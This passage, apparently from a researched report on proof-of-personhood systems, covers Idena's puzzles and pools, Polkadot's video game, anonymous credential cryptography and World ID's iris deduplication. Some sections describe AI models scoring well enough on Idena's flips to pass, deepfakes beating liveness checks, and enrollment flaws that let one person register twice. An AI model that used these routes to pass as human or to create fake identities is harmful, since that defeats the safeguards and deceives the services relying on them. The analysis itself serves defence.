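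Delegation changed this, although it let the operators take more of the money. In May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts had 61% of accounts but 2.4% of votes, while independent accounts had 27% of accounts and 89% of votes. Idena had protected its elections by giving up on one person, one vote, so members of honest family pools also lost their separate votes. An operator could have released accounts from a pool and regained their votes after three more ceremonies, but the researchers never saw anyone do it.

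The independent members used their majority to change the rewards. Operators were selling their tokens as soon as they got them, which pushed down the price, and the number of nodes was falling. Under the rule that midenaio (2022), in *IIP-5*, proposed that July, the reward for running the ledger became proportional to an account's stake raised to the power of 0.9. If an operator divides a stake *S* equally among *k* accounts, the total reward is proportional to

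k × (S/k)^0.9 = k^0.1 × S^0.9

Splitting a stake across 500 accounts now earned only 1.86 times as much as keeping it in one, compared with 500 times as much under the old rule. But a member with ten times the stake now earned almost eight times as much, so Idena had partly returned to paying the rich more, which it had set out to avoid.

One of the three biggest networks of pools, with 1,280 accounts at its peak, died out after this change. The Indonesian pool, with more than 1,400 accounts, closed after two further changes. The falling token price may have contributed, but either way the operators left when they stopped making money. Idena was still active in March 2025, when it supplied one of the proofs of personhood that users could add to Gitcoin Passport, a collection of evidence that an account belongs to a unique person (Gitcoin's *IDENA* (2025)).

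### Can AI solve Idena's puzzles?

*FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025) tested AI models on 11,674 old flips. People had answered 95.3% of them correctly, and guessing would get 50%. The best single model, GPT-4 Turbo, got 77.9%, and 15 models voting together got 85.2%.

Idena requires a score of 75% for verified status, so both results were already high enough for a voting account. Human status requires 92% over at least 24 flips, or at least 23 of the first 24 correct. If each flip is an independent test, GPT-4 Turbo would reach that score about 2% of the time and the 15 models about 11%. An average person would reach it only 69% of the time, so Idena couldn't raise the required score much without excluding more of its honest members.

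These models are now old. They also did better when given another program's written descriptions of the pictures than when given the pictures themselves. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 75.2% from descriptions and 69.6% from images. Much of their difficulty was therefore probably in interpreting images, which newer models do far better, as their CAPTCHA scores suggest. The test used flips from before 2022, when Idena began adding noise to its pictures to confuse AI, but the best models of late 2026 could very likely still reach 92%.

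*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) proposes 27 new types of puzzle that people solve intuitively while AI agents get lost in planning. Continuing to add new types might keep AI out for a while. AI that can solve the puzzles is a greater danger to Idena than to an ordinary website, because Idena also relies on them to show that each account belongs to a different person. One person can't solve 500 people's puzzles in two minutes, but software that can solve one set can solve 500 at the same time, so its operator wouldn't need to pay anyone.

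### Polkadot's weekly game

A newer project from Polkadot, a large blockchain network, relies on other people instead of puzzles. According to Polkadot's *Proof of Personhood*, the network's founder, Gavin Wood, asked its members in November 2025 for $3 million to fund a giveaway of tokens to verified people. *How Polkadot Proof of Personhood Works* (Thiolliere, 2026) describes Humanity, one of the mechanisms under development.

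A player first registers with a phone that passes certain security checks, or pays a deposit. At a fixed time each week, the software puts everyone into random groups of six on live video. Each player in turn invents a gesture for the other five to copy. Players then approve or reject one another, and after a second round with different people a player can have up to ten approvals. Votes from players the system already recognizes count for more. Anyone trying to maintain three registrations would have to copy three different sets of gestures at once.

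Recognition takes more than one good week. The first game adds 1 to a player's score, the second in a row adds 2, the third adds 3, and so on, so the score after *k* games in a row is k(k + 1)/2. If the threshold for recognition were 100, a newcomer would need 14 weeks. Missing a game subtracts points and ends the streak. Recognized players lose their status if they miss too many games, and the rules become stricter as membership grows.

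Thiolliere acknowledges that players can collude and that members can sell or share their credentials, and calls for simulations and adversarial tests. No results have appeared yet. In September 2026, developer documentation in Polkadot's *Individuality* still described features that didn't work on the test network. The personhood check in Polkadot's own app uses biometrics. Kusama, Polkadot's experimental sister network, has a fund for decentralized personhood projects, but in February 2026 the fund was still setting up its rules (Kusama's *PoP Bounty* (2026)).

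The game probably stops anyone who can only replay recordings. An AI that could copy gestures convincingly on live video would defeat it, just as a good puzzle solver would defeat Idena. Giving tokens to each recognized person also offers the kind of reward that attracted operators to Idena.

### What the designs cost honest users and attackers

| System | Cost to an honest user | Cost to an attacker of one more account |
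|---|---|---|
| Pseudonym party, Encointer | Attending in person at a fixed time | Another person who attends |
| BrightID | Meeting or calling people who will vouch | More connections to real members, or another convincing video call |
| Proof of Humanity | A public video, a deposit and a voucher | Another face, deposit and voucher |
| Idena | Up to half an hour at a fixed time every one to three weeks | Another person's half hour, or software that solves flips |
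| Polkadot's game | A live video session every week | Another player every week, or software that passes for one |

Making a test harder or more frequent burdens both attackers and honest members, because an attacker can hire a person to do whatever an honest member does. Hiring someone for fourteen half-hour sessions of Polkadot's game would cost about $15 at the Russian wage in the Idena study. An honest member with a job and children may find it harder to attend 14 fixed appointments than an attacker would find it to pay $15. But a recurring test makes the attacker keep paying, while a single video call or party requires only one payment.

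Meeting in person can also make it harder to buy control of someone's vote, an advantage the table leaves out. At Idena's online ceremonies, operators could put their own software between the participants and the keys, so some people never had access to the accounts they had earned. A town that holds a pseudonym party can have residents vote by secret ballot before they leave the hall. Somebody could still pay them to come, but couldn't check how they voted.

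## How does a personhood credential prove humanity without revealing identity?

The communities in the previous section tried to count people without a central authority. Personhood credentials keep an authority but use cryptography to limit what it can learn. This authority, called the issuer, checks that Alice is a person who hasn't enrolled before and gives her a credential to keep on her phone. Websites can then check that she holds a credential and isn't using it twice, without learning her name.

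Adler and colleagues argued for such credentials in August 2024. The group of 32 came from universities, OpenAI, Microsoft, a venture capital firm and several digital identity groups. They disagreed about the best way to check people and said they weren't endorsing any existing system. World ID, one such system, scans people's irises. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, helped the group with explanations and was co-founded by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. Researchers have worked on the cryptography behind anonymous credentials since the 1980s.

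### What the 2024 proposal requires

Adler and colleagues set two requirements:

- Credential limit: each issuer gives a person at most one credential. Credentials also expire, or holders have to confirm them regularly, so that stolen or sold ones stop working.
- Unlinkable pseudonyms: a holder has a separate pseudonym at each service. Nobody can trace a pseudonym to its holder or match it with the holder's pseudonyms elsewhere, even if the issuer and all the services combine their records.

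Many national identity systems meet only the credential limit. Estonians, for example, can sign contracts online with their identity cards, but the system isn't designed to hide who is signing.

An issuer could be a government, a company or a charity, and it could serve one town or the whole world. A state could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number, so biometrics are optional. British Columbia was already issuing something similar in 2024. Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that nobody has to depend on one. But a person who qualifies with three issuers can open three accounts at a service that accepts all of them.

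### The life of a credential

Suppose Alice gets her credential from a county office and uses it to join a gardening forum:

1. Her phone generates a long random secret. In World's software, according to *walletkit-core*, it is 32 bytes long, which makes guessing it hopeless.
2. The office checks that Alice is a person and hasn't enrolled before.
3. Her phone sends the office a scrambled version of the secret. The office either signs it or adds it to a public list.
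4. When Alice joins the forum, her phone proves that it knows a secret the office has approved, without showing which one. It also sends a nullifier, a code that it computes from the secret and the forum's name.
5. The forum checks the proof and stores the nullifier.

The office could more simply sign Alice's public key and have her show that signature everywhere, but services could then track her, because the key and signature would be the same each time. The European Union's digital identity wallet has this problem. Member states must offer the wallet to residents by the end of 2026, and the law forbids issuers from tracking how people use it. Yet *EUDI Wallet & Anonymous Credentials* (Lehmann, 2026) points out that the wallet's technical rules rely on ordinary signatures. A wallet can request a batch of credentials and use each one only once, which stops two services from matching their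 users. But the issuer signed every credential in the batch, so if a service passes one of Alice's on to the issuer, the issuer can still recognize it.

### How an issuer can sign what it cannot see

The cryptographer David Chaum proposed a solution in 1982, the blind signature. It works as if Alice put a letter in an envelope lined with carbon paper. The issuer signs the outside, the signature goes through to the letter, and Alice takes the letter out.

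In the RSA signature system, the issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, private. All results are remainders after division by n. The issuer signs a message m by computing m^d, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e, which gives m again. To hide m, Alice picks a random number r and sends the issuer

m × r^e

The issuer signs this and returns

(m × r^e)^d = m^d × r

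Alice divides by r and has m^d, a valid signature on her message.

Suppose n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, Alice's message is 5, and her random number is 2. She computes 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33, and sends the issuer the remainder, 7. The issuer computes 7⁷, divides by 33, and returns the remainder, 28. Alice divides that by her random number to get her signature, 14. The signature is correct because 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, her message, when divided by 33. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28. Almost any other message could also have produced that 7 with a different random number, so the issuer can't tell from its records which signature is Alice's. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits.

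A blind signature is enough for a single use. The town could sign one token for each resident and accept each token once in its poll about the main street. But if Alice showed the same token to the forum, the town and the forum could tell that the same person had used both. To prevent that, she would need a new token for every service, but then the forum couldn't recognize her if she came back with another one after a ban.

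### How a holder can prove what she does not show

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. One of the simplest, devised by Claus Schnorr, proves that Alice knows a secret s. Everyone knows a number g and her public key y = g^s, but nobody can work out s from them. The proof has three steps:

1. Alice's phone picks a random number k and sends t = g^k.
2. The service replies with a random number c.
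3. The phone sends z = k + c × s.

The service checks that g^z = t × y^c. Someone who didn't know s could prepare a correct answer for only one value of c and would have to hope that the service chose it. The service learns nothing about s because k hides it. The service could even have invented the whole exchange by choosing c and z first and then calculating t from them.

This proof still shows Alice's public key, which would identify her. *Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026) describes two ways to avoid that. Issuers can use a special signature that works well with zero-knowledge proofs, or holders can add a general-purpose proof to the ordinary signatures that issuers already use.

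BBS signatures, named after Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, are the special kind. The issuer has a private number x. Alice's phone and the issuer combine her secret, which the phone has already scrambled, and details such as an expiry date into one value, B. The signature consists of two values, A and e, for which

A^(x + e) = B

Each time Alice visits a service, her phone picks a new random number r and sends A^r and (B / A^e)^r. Since A^x = B / A^e, the second value is the first raised to the power x, which the service can check with the issuer's public key. Both values change with every visit, so they can't be used to track her. The phone also proves, much as in Schnorr's method, that it knows the secret inside B. Otherwise a service could disguise the two values again and pass them off as its own credential.

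A general-purpose proof lets Alice show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs. Such a proof can also work without a signature from the issuer. In a sketch by Adler and colleagues, the issuer publishes a list of public keys, one for each holder, and Alice uses a membership proof to show that she has the private key for one of them.

To keep the proof short, the issuer can hash the keys in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remains. For 1,048,576 holders, this takes 20 rounds. Alice's phone then proves that her key, combined with 20 other hashes, produces the final hash, and the service sees only the final hash. An earlier version of World ID used Semaphore, a system based on such proofs.

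A membership proof hides Alice only among the other people on the list. If the county has enrolled 40 people, the forum knows she is one of those 40.

### How nullifiers limit each person to one account

So far, Alice could join the forum a thousand times, because each proof looks new. The nullifier prevents this:

nullifier = F(secret, service name, period)

F is a hash or a similar function that always gives the same result for the same inputs but can't be run backward. The period might be a year or a particular vote. Alice's proof also has to show that the nullifier comes from the secret in her credential, or she could make up a new nullifier each time.

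Only the holder should know the secret used to compute nullifiers. *zk-X509* (2026), which describes a way to reuse existing digital certificates, warns against making nullifiers from a public key, because banks and government websites that had seen the key could compute the nullifiers and track its owner. A passport number would be just as bad, because an issuer could try all one billion nine-digit numbers in seconds. In *BioBind*, Wang, Wu and Zhang (2026) propose a system in which the holder chooses the secret and the enrollment station receives only its hash, so the station can't compute the nullifiers.

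Alice's phone also has to check the service's name. Otherwise, the forum could claim to be the town's poll, get the same nullifiers as the poll, and match its members with voters.

Suppose Alice uses her credential for both the poll and the forum. With the codes shortened to four characters, this might happen:

| What Alice does | Nullifier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Registers for the 2026 poll | 81c4 | The town accepts her. |
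| Joins the forum | e07b | The forum accepts her. |
| Tries to open a second forum account with a new email address | e07b | The forum refuses because it has this code already. |
| Posts spam, gets banned and tries to return | e07b | The forum refuses because it has banned this code. |
| Votes in the poll | 81c4 | The town counts her vote. |
| Tries the forum again in 2027 | 5d92 | The forum accepts her as a new member. |

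Alice can't get around the ban with a new email address, phone number or browser, because the nullifier doesn't depend on any of them. The ban doesn't affect her vote, since nothing connects e07b to 81c4. She can return in 2027 only because the forum includes the year in its nullifiers. If it left out the year, the ban would last as long as her secret, but so would the record of everything she did there.

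### What each party can learn

In this example, the parties can learn the following:

- The county office knows whatever it checked at enrollment, such as Alice's name, and when she enrolled. It doesn't learn where or when she uses the credential.
- The town knows that someone with a county credential has voted, and how. It doesn't learn her name or that she belongs to the forum.
- The forum knows what one member posted and that the same person tried to register twice. It doesn't learn her name or her vote.
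- If all three combine their records, they have a list of names and two lists of codes. The credential gives them no way to match an entry on one list with an entry on another.

A credential holder may still be identifiable in other ways. Adler and colleagues point out that websites can already recognize people by their browsers, and a credential doesn't prevent this. They also warn issuers that enrollment times can reveal who someone is. If Alice enrolls at 10:02 and somebody joins a forum at 10:04, it's easy to guess that the new member is Alice. Wang and colleagues note that on a blockchain, anyone can see nullifiers and the payments that fund an account.

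The proof usually also reveals who issued the credential. A county credential reveals roughly where Alice lives to the forum, while one from a national issuer would reveal much less.

### Why expiry, revocation and lost phones cause trouble

The example assumes that Alice keeps the same secret and never loses her phone. Handling a changed secret or a lost phone usually means giving up some privacy or weakening the credential limit.

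Expiry is the easiest to handle. If Alice showed her exact expiry date, a service could narrow her down to the people who enrolled on the same day. She can instead prove that the date is in the future, or the issuer can give everyone who enrolls in the same quarter the same date. Renewal is harder. If Alice can choose a new secret when she renews, she gets new nullifiers everywhere and escapes all her existing bans. To make her keep her old secret, the issuer needs some record of which credential was hers.

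Revocation means canceling a credential before it expires, for instance because someone stole it. An issuer that keeps a membership list can remove the holder's key from it. Otherwise, the issuer can publish a list of canceled credentials, and holders prove that theirs isn't on it. *A Scalable, Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Identity and Verifiable Data Sharing Framework* (2025) describes a prototype that does this with an accumulator, a short value that stands for the whole list.

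But the issuer has to know which credential to cancel. An issuer can protect privacy by recording only that it has accepted a particular ID card, not which credential it issued. That record stops a second enrollment with the same card, but if Joe reports a theft, the issuer can't find his credential. It also can't cancel a spammer's credential if all it gets from the forum is a nullifier. The forum's ban therefore applies only to that forum, and the spammer can move on to another service.

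Holders also need up-to-date lists to make their proofs. If Alice's phone asks the issuer for her part of the list whenever she signs in somewhere, the issuer learns when she uses her credential. She can avoid this by downloading the whole list, but a list of a million holders at 32 bytes each is 32 megabytes.

A lost phone is the hardest problem. Suppose Alice votes on Monday, reports her phone lost on Tuesday and gets a new credential with a new secret. On Wednesday she can vote again. Canceling the old credential doesn't help, because the town can't tell that the old and new nullifiers belong to the same person. All the possible solutions have a price:

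- Alice can keep a backup of her secret. But anyone who steals the backup can impersonate her and can also compute her nullifiers, which show every service she has joined.
- The issuer can store the secret, or calculate it again from her passport. Then the issuer can compute her nullifiers too.
- The issuer can make her wait until the old credential expires. That keeps her from voting twice, but honest people who lose their phones also have to wait.

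Adler and colleagues suggest that issuers that store no identifying information could use backup codes, security questions or hardware tokens to recover lost credentials. They think an issuer might reasonably accept an imperfect recovery process to protect privacy. Credentials that expire quickly would shorten the wait for a new one, and Alice could get a credential from another issuer in the meantime. But making replacements easier to get also makes it easier for one person to collect several identities.

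Rate limits raise a similar conflict. Suppose the forum allows five posts a day. It could give each member one nullifier per day and count the posts, but then it would know which posts came from the same person. Alternatively, Alice's phone could include a number from 1 to 5 among the inputs of F and prove that it is in that range. Her five posts would then have five unrelated codes, and a sixth would have to repeat one. The forum could enforce its limit without connecting her posts, but if it banned her for one of them, it couldn't identify the other four. Similarly, if a service lets each person have three unlinked accounts, a ban on one doesn't affect the other two. IETF's *ARC Cryptography* (2026), a draft by the organization that develops internet standards, describes an anonymous credential with a built-in rate limit. Only someone with the issuer's private key can check it, so it suits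 a service that issues its own credentials better than one that accepts credentials from other issuers.

### How fast the proofs are

By Lehmann's rough estimates, a BBS proof takes about 10 milliseconds and 1 kilobyte, while a general-purpose proof based on ECDSA, the most common ordinary signature for digital identity, takes about 400 milliseconds and 300 kilobytes.

BBS doesn't fit current phones, though it otherwise looks like the obvious choice. To keep people from copying credentials, the European wallet has to tie each one to a key inside the phone's security chip, and these chips support only ECDSA. A large quantum computer could also forge BBS signatures. According to *libZK* (Frigo, shelat and colleagues, 2026), the EU, Apple and Google would rather not introduce new systems with that weakness. Lehmann thinks phones will have to keep using ECDSA in the short term but sees no such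 obstacle for issuers, whose servers are much easier to upgrade.

Google's Longfellow makes general-purpose proofs about documents already signed with ECDSA. Frigo (2025) explained on a mailing list that each proof covers two signatures, the issuer's on the document and the phone's on a fresh challenge from the service. eid-privacy (2025) reports that a proof about a mobile ID document took 1.17 seconds to make and 0.68 seconds to check on a Pixel 6 phone, and that the proof was about 300 kilobytes.

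Those times date from 2024, and by March 2026 Frigo and colleagues had made Longfellow more than 20% faster. Proving possession of a single ECDSA signature took 16.7 milliseconds on a Mac with an M4 chip, a time they describe as close to that of BBS. A complete ID document takes longer because the proof must cover both signatures and the document's contents. A proof for a signature designed to resist quantum computers took 858 milliseconds on the same Mac. Three security reviews found no problems with the method itself, and the EU planned to include it as an experimental feature in its specifications for age checks.

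World used ProveKit, another general-purpose toolkit, in World ID before releasing it to outside developers in September 2026. Unchained reports that it makes a proof in two to three seconds on an iPhone SE 3 and in under 30 seconds on a cheap Android phone. World is working on a second version with smaller and faster proofs. The age check in the 2025 prototype with the accumulator took about 3.5 seconds and used about 45 kilobytes, and the service checked it in less than 5 milliseconds.

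Most of these tests involved ages or identity documents. A personhood proof also needs a nullifier, but that should add little time, since it takes only about one extra hash. Speed no longer seems a serious obstacle on a decent phone. Waiting half a minute at every login on a cheap phone would be annoying, but a service could ask for the proof only once, when someone registers.

ProveKit also avoids a danger in older proof systems. According to The Block's *World open-sources ProveKit, a zero-knowledge identity proving toolkit* (2026), the earlier version of World ID used Groth16. To set up Groth16, someone has to generate secret numbers and then destroy them. Anyone who kept the numbers could forge proofs for people who don't exist, each with its own nullifier, and services couldn't tell these proofs from real ones. The forger could mount an unlimited Sybil attack, though holders' privacy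 would remain intact. ProveKit needs no such setup, although World is considering adding support for Groth16 because blockchains can check its proofs cheaply.

### Which claims the proof supports

The proof supports two of the five claims about an account, humanity and uniqueness. Both depend on how well the issuer checked Alice when she enrolled, and uniqueness holds only among people with credentials from the same issuer. By design, the proof provides no evidence about naming.

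The credential doesn't show that Alice is present or that she wrote a message either, because her phone makes the same proof whether she or a program is using the account. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who verifies a dating profile and then lets an AI agent use it to deceive people. The credential can't prevent that, but it can stop the same person from running a hundred such profiles.

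## How does an issuer check that an applicant is a living person who has not enrolled before?

Cryptography can't correct a mistake made at enrollment. If the county office enrolls Joe twice, his two secrets produce unrelated nullifiers, so every service counts him as two people. If a forum bans him under one nullifier, he can still take part under the other.

Issuers have three main ways to check applicants, and they can combine them:

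| Route | Evidence of a living person | Evidence of no earlier enrollment | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government document | A state issued it, and the applicant's face matches the photo | Nobody has used this document number before | People without the right document |
| Biometrics | A liveness check | The scan matches no earlier one | People whom the scanner can't read, or who refuse a scan |
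| Meeting in person | Staff can see the applicant | None, without a document, a scan or a simultaneous event | People who can't make the trip |

### Documents and their chips

A picture of a document is weak evidence. In April 2025 the Polish investor Borys Musielak used ChatGPT to make a convincing image of a passport in about five minutes. The chip in a modern passport is much harder to fake. It holds the owner's name, photograph and passport number, along with the issuing state's signature on that data, and an ordinary phone can read it. Changing the photograph makes the signature check fail. Many chips also hold a private key that never leaves the chip, so an attacker can't clone the chip just by copying its data.

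A genuine chip doesn't show who is holding the passport, so the issuer still has to compare the passport's photo with a selfie, and AI can generate selfies too. Adler and colleagues list selfie checks among the methods that capable AI may defeat, and urge standards bodies to reconsider how much confidence to place in them.

Passport numbers are also an imperfect test of uniqueness. The number usually changes when Alice renews her passport, and a dual citizen has two passports at once. Comparing names and birth dates instead would mistake different people who share both for the same person. A state can avoid most of these problems by using a number that people keep for life, such as a tax number, but then the credential is only as accurate as the state's register.

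In 2022 the World Bank estimated that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. An issuer that accepted only passport chips would exclude them, along with the many people who have an identity card but no passport. According to Dock, a digital identity company, World chose biometrics partly because they don't depend on legal identity systems.

### Meeting in person

Adler and colleagues rely on the fact that AI can't convincingly imitate a person offline. A clerk who meets an applicant across a desk can be sure the applicant is human. But the clerk won't remember everyone, and the same person can go to a different office next week. Meeting in person therefore prevents people from enrolling twice only if everyone enrolls at the same time, as at a pseudonym party, or if the clerk also checks a document or takes a scan.

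The issuer also has to trust its clerks. A corrupt clerk could enroll people who never came, and one who checks documents all day could become as inattentive as the guests who accepted Krafft's card.

In-person appointments exclude people who are ill, in prison or far from an office. World's scans require a visit. In April 2026 the company planned to put most people in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles within five to ten minutes of a scanner, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Few other places are likely to get such coverage soon.

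### Why faces are not enough

Checking Alice's selfie against her passport photo takes one comparison. Deduplication compares her with everyone who has ever enrolled, and each comparison could produce a false match, in which the software mistakes her for someone else.

In *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, Daugman takes one false match per 1,000 comparisons as a good standard for face recognition. At that rate, a group of 38 people probably contains a false match, because it has 703 pairs to compare. If face recognition were a thousand times as accurate, the group could grow only to 1,177 before a false match became likely. Face recognition also fails to tell identical twins apart, and they make up about 1% of people. Irises differ between twins, and even between one person's two eyes.

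### How World ID compares irises

World's scanner, the Orb, is about the size of a football (Nusca, 2026, in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*). It photographs the applicant's face and eyes, and software turns each iris into a string of bits called an iris code. According to WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, an unofficial copy of part of World's white paper, filters measure the fine pattern of light and dark at many points on the iris. The software records where the light and dark bands fall but not how strong they are, because lighting and blur change their strength much more than their position.

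World's iris codes are 12,800 bits long, according to Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale MPC*. Each comes with a mask that marks the bits hidden by eyelashes or eyelids. The distance between two codes is

distance = bits that disagree / bits visible in both codes

If 10,000 bits are visible in both codes and 2,500 of them differ, the distance is 0.25. The system declares a match if the distance is below a set threshold. It also tries 31 slightly rotated versions of the new code, in case the applicant's head was tilted, and it checks both eyes.

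Codes from different eyes disagree in about half their bits, as if each bit were a coin toss. Neighboring bits are related, so Daugman estimates that his own 2,048-bit codes contain only as much randomness as 245 independent tosses. Even so, the chance of getting fewer than 30% heads in 245 tosses is less than one in a billion, so software can tolerate many errors from a poor image and still rarely confuse two people.

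### How to search codes that nobody can read

A central list of iris codes would attract thieves, so World uses secure multiparty computation to split each code among several organizations. To split the number 1, for example, the Orb might pick 20,000 and 50,000 at random, then choose 61,073 as the third number so that the total, 131,073, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 65,536. Anyone missing one of the three numbers can't work out the original.

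The organizations can compare codes without putting them back together. In Bloemen and colleagues' design, each visible bit becomes 1 or −1, and each hidden bit becomes 0. Multiplying two codes position by position and adding up the results gives the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements. In the example above, the total is 7,500 − 2,500 = 5,000. With a threshold of 0.3, any total above 4,000 would count as a match, so these two codes would match. The organizations do the calculation on their shares and reveal only whether the new code matched anything.

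The system made 4.29 billion comparisons a second with eight high-end graphics processors at each of three organizations. Checking a newcomer's two eyes in 31 positions against 20 million people takes 1.24 billion comparisons, or about 0.3 seconds. Checking against a billion people would take around 14 seconds.

The design assumes that most of the organizations are honest and that all of them follow the procedure. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* names the operators as the blockchain company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean university KAIST and a research center at Berkeley. Neither the World Foundation nor Tools for Humanity runs any of the computers.

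### How errors grow with the number of people

Suppose each comparison has a false match rate of f, and N people have already enrolled. An honest newcomer has to avoid a false match N times, so the chance of a wrongful refusal is

1 − (1 − f)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−fN)

If f is one in a billion, the issuer would wrongly refuse 2% of newcomers once 20 million people have enrolled, and would already have turned away about 200,000 honest people. With a billion enrolled, it would wrongly refuse 63% of newcomers. Keeping that rate at 0.1% with a billion enrolled requires an f of about one in a trillion.

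Issuers can lower the false match rate, f, by demanding a closer match. In tests by the US standards agency NIST that Daugman cites, comparisons of single eyes produced one false match in 3.4 million at a threshold of 0.33, one in 2 billion at 0.30 and one in 40 billion at 0.28. Even the strictest threshold would wrongly refuse 2.5% of newcomers to a system with a billion people.

Requiring both eyes to match helps much more. A person's two irises are almost unrelated, so the false match rate falls to roughly f × f. Daugman puts this at about 1 in 10²⁰ for a threshold of 0.29 and considers even one false match among 12 billion people unlikely. Daugman's own formula gives about an even chance of at least one, but the risk to an individual newcomer is still tiny.

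The cost of requiring both eyes to match is that more repeat applicants get through, since Joe can enroll again if the software fails to recognize either eye. World's white paper gives three pairs of single-eye error rates. If errors in the two eyes are independent, they imply:

| Source of the rates | Honest newcomers refused if either eye counts, with 20 million enrolled | Honest newcomers refused if both eyes must match, with a billion enrolled | Repeat applicants missed if both eyes must match |
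|---|---|---|---|
| Daugman's earlier results | 99% | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| A leading algorithm from NEC | 33% | 0.00001% | 9% |
| World's cautious early estimate | Nearly 100% | 0.1% | 1% |

World reports that its system performed about as well as Daugman's. The white paper concludes that a system for billions of people must require both eyes to match before refusing an applicant as a duplicate. Bloemen and colleagues, however, describe the second eye as extra protection against missed duplicates, which suggests that a match in either eye was enough for refusal in 2024. At the error rates in the table, that rule would by now refuse a large share of first-time applicants, so World has probably changed the rule or greatly reduced its errors.

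Independent tests have found higher rates of missed duplicates. In May 2026, NIST published results for one two-eye algorithm on a database of 500,000 people. With the threshold set to wrongly match one newcomer in 1,000, or about two false matches per billion comparisons, the algorithm missed 0.61% of people who were already enrolled. At the same threshold, it would wrongly refuse about 3.5% of newcomers to a database of 18 million people and 86% at a billion. But tightening the threshold to reduce wrongful matches from one newcomer in 100 to one in 1,000 raised the miss rate only from 0.51% to 0.61%.

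These tests don't measure deliberate cheating. NIST says misses tend to happen when people blink, move or look away, and one blink can spoil both images because a camera captures both eyes at almost the same instant. Joe could do any of these on purpose, so the scanner has to reject poor images. When Wang and colleagues tested face recognition, people who deliberately changed their appearance got past deduplication in 1.8% of attempts. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have a 60% chance of success. Wang and colleagues therefore want staff to supervise enrollment and limit the number of attempts.

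### Why deduplication needs a liveness check

Deduplication does not protect against invented people. A randomly generated iris code differs from every real one in about half its bits, so the software would count a thousand such codes as a thousand new people. Only the liveness check can stop them, and more accurate iris matching does not improve that check.

An attacker can hold a photograph, a mask or a screen in front of the camera, or can bypass the camera and feed a synthetic video straight into the software. The second method is especially dangerous when applicants enroll on their own phones, because they control the device. An issuer's own scanner can sign its images to show where they came from. According to WorldDAO, the Orb is the only component in this process that others have to trust. Someone who extracted an Orb's signing key might therefore be able to enroll people who don't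 exist.

Synthetic faces are already good enough to fool people. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that realistic fake videos of OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly filled the feed of the company's Sora 2 app after it launched in September 2025. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a video call on which every other participant was a deepfake. Neither case tested an automated liveness check, which may detect details that people miss, but a deepfake might well fool a clerk who enrolls applicants by video call.

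World's product for Zoom addresses this problem by comparing the face the Orb photographed with a live selfie and frames from the call. If all three match, a badge appears on the participant's video. The badge lasts 24 hours on that Zoom account by default, and an employer can extend this to 30 days.

### How correct checks can still admit duplicates

The steps between the camera and the matching software can fail even if both work perfectly. Wang and colleagues describe an applicant who starts two enrollments at once. Neither scan is in the database yet, so the software correctly reports both as new, and the applicant gets two credentials. The issuer can prevent this by rejecting any result if the database has changed since the search.

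An applicant might also submit a genuine scan for the search and then a meaningless one for storage. The search correctly finds no match, but the database never records the genuine scan, so the applicant can enroll again. To prevent this, the issuer has to make sure that the scan it searches for, the scan it stores and the credential it issues all come from the same capture.

Ordinary programming errors can also allow multiple sign-ups. Least Authority's *MPC Circuit Security Audit Report* (2025) reviewed software for World's system of splitting iris codes and found a missing check that would have allowed them.

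### Whom an iris scan leaves out

Between one in 40,000 and one in 100,000 people are born with little or no iris, which would be 10,000 to 25,000 people in a system with a billion. Others have lost an eye or have an injury that hides the iris. The algorithm in NIST's May 2026 results never failed to process a person's images, but a camera had already managed to photograph everyone in the test, so the result is weak evidence about anyone else.

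False matches are also more common in some populations. Daugman estimates that iris codes contain between about 225 and 265 bits of randomness, depending on ethnic group, and a West African sample was near the lower end at 228. Based on these estimates, the single-eye false match rate at a threshold of 0.28 would be about 58 times as high at 225 bits as at 265. If a billion people from one group enrolled with one eye each, a newcomer would face a 7% risk of wrongful refusal at 225 bits and a 0.1% risk at 265. With two eyes and a strict threshold, both risks are tiny, but error rates could still differ greatly between groups without the average showing it.

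People who are wrongly refused may find it hard to appeal. World's multiparty design can conceal which stored code matched, so staff couldn't simply compare the applicant with the person whose code it was. An issuer that wants to include everyone needs another way to enroll people, such as a document check. But if it doesn't link the two methods, people who can use both could enroll twice.

### Has World escaped PGP's problem?

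New PGP users had to collect signatures before the signatures were of any use. World offered people its own cryptocurrency for having their eyes scanned, so they got something even if no website accepted the credential. The offer attracted users, but regulators in several countries objected to it, and by October 2026 the coin had lost about 95% of its peak value.

World had verified 10 million people by January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks*. By April 2026 it had verified 17.9 million, about 1.1 million of them in North America, and in June Fortune (2026) still reported nearly 18 million. Tools for Humanity hopes to verify everyone on Earth. At the average pace from January 2025 to April 2026, about 530,000 people a month, reaching even a billion would take more than 150 years.

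The company now relies more on benefits from other services. Tinder gives verified users a badge and, for a limited time, five free boosts to their profiles (Business Wire). Musicians can reserve concert tickets for verified people, and in April 2026 DocuSign was testing World ID for digital signatures. Zoom made World ID available to business customers in October. Services can also accept a selfie or a government ID instead of an Orb scan. That makes joining easier, but a selfie is probably much weaker evidence of uniqueness, for the reasons Daugman gives.

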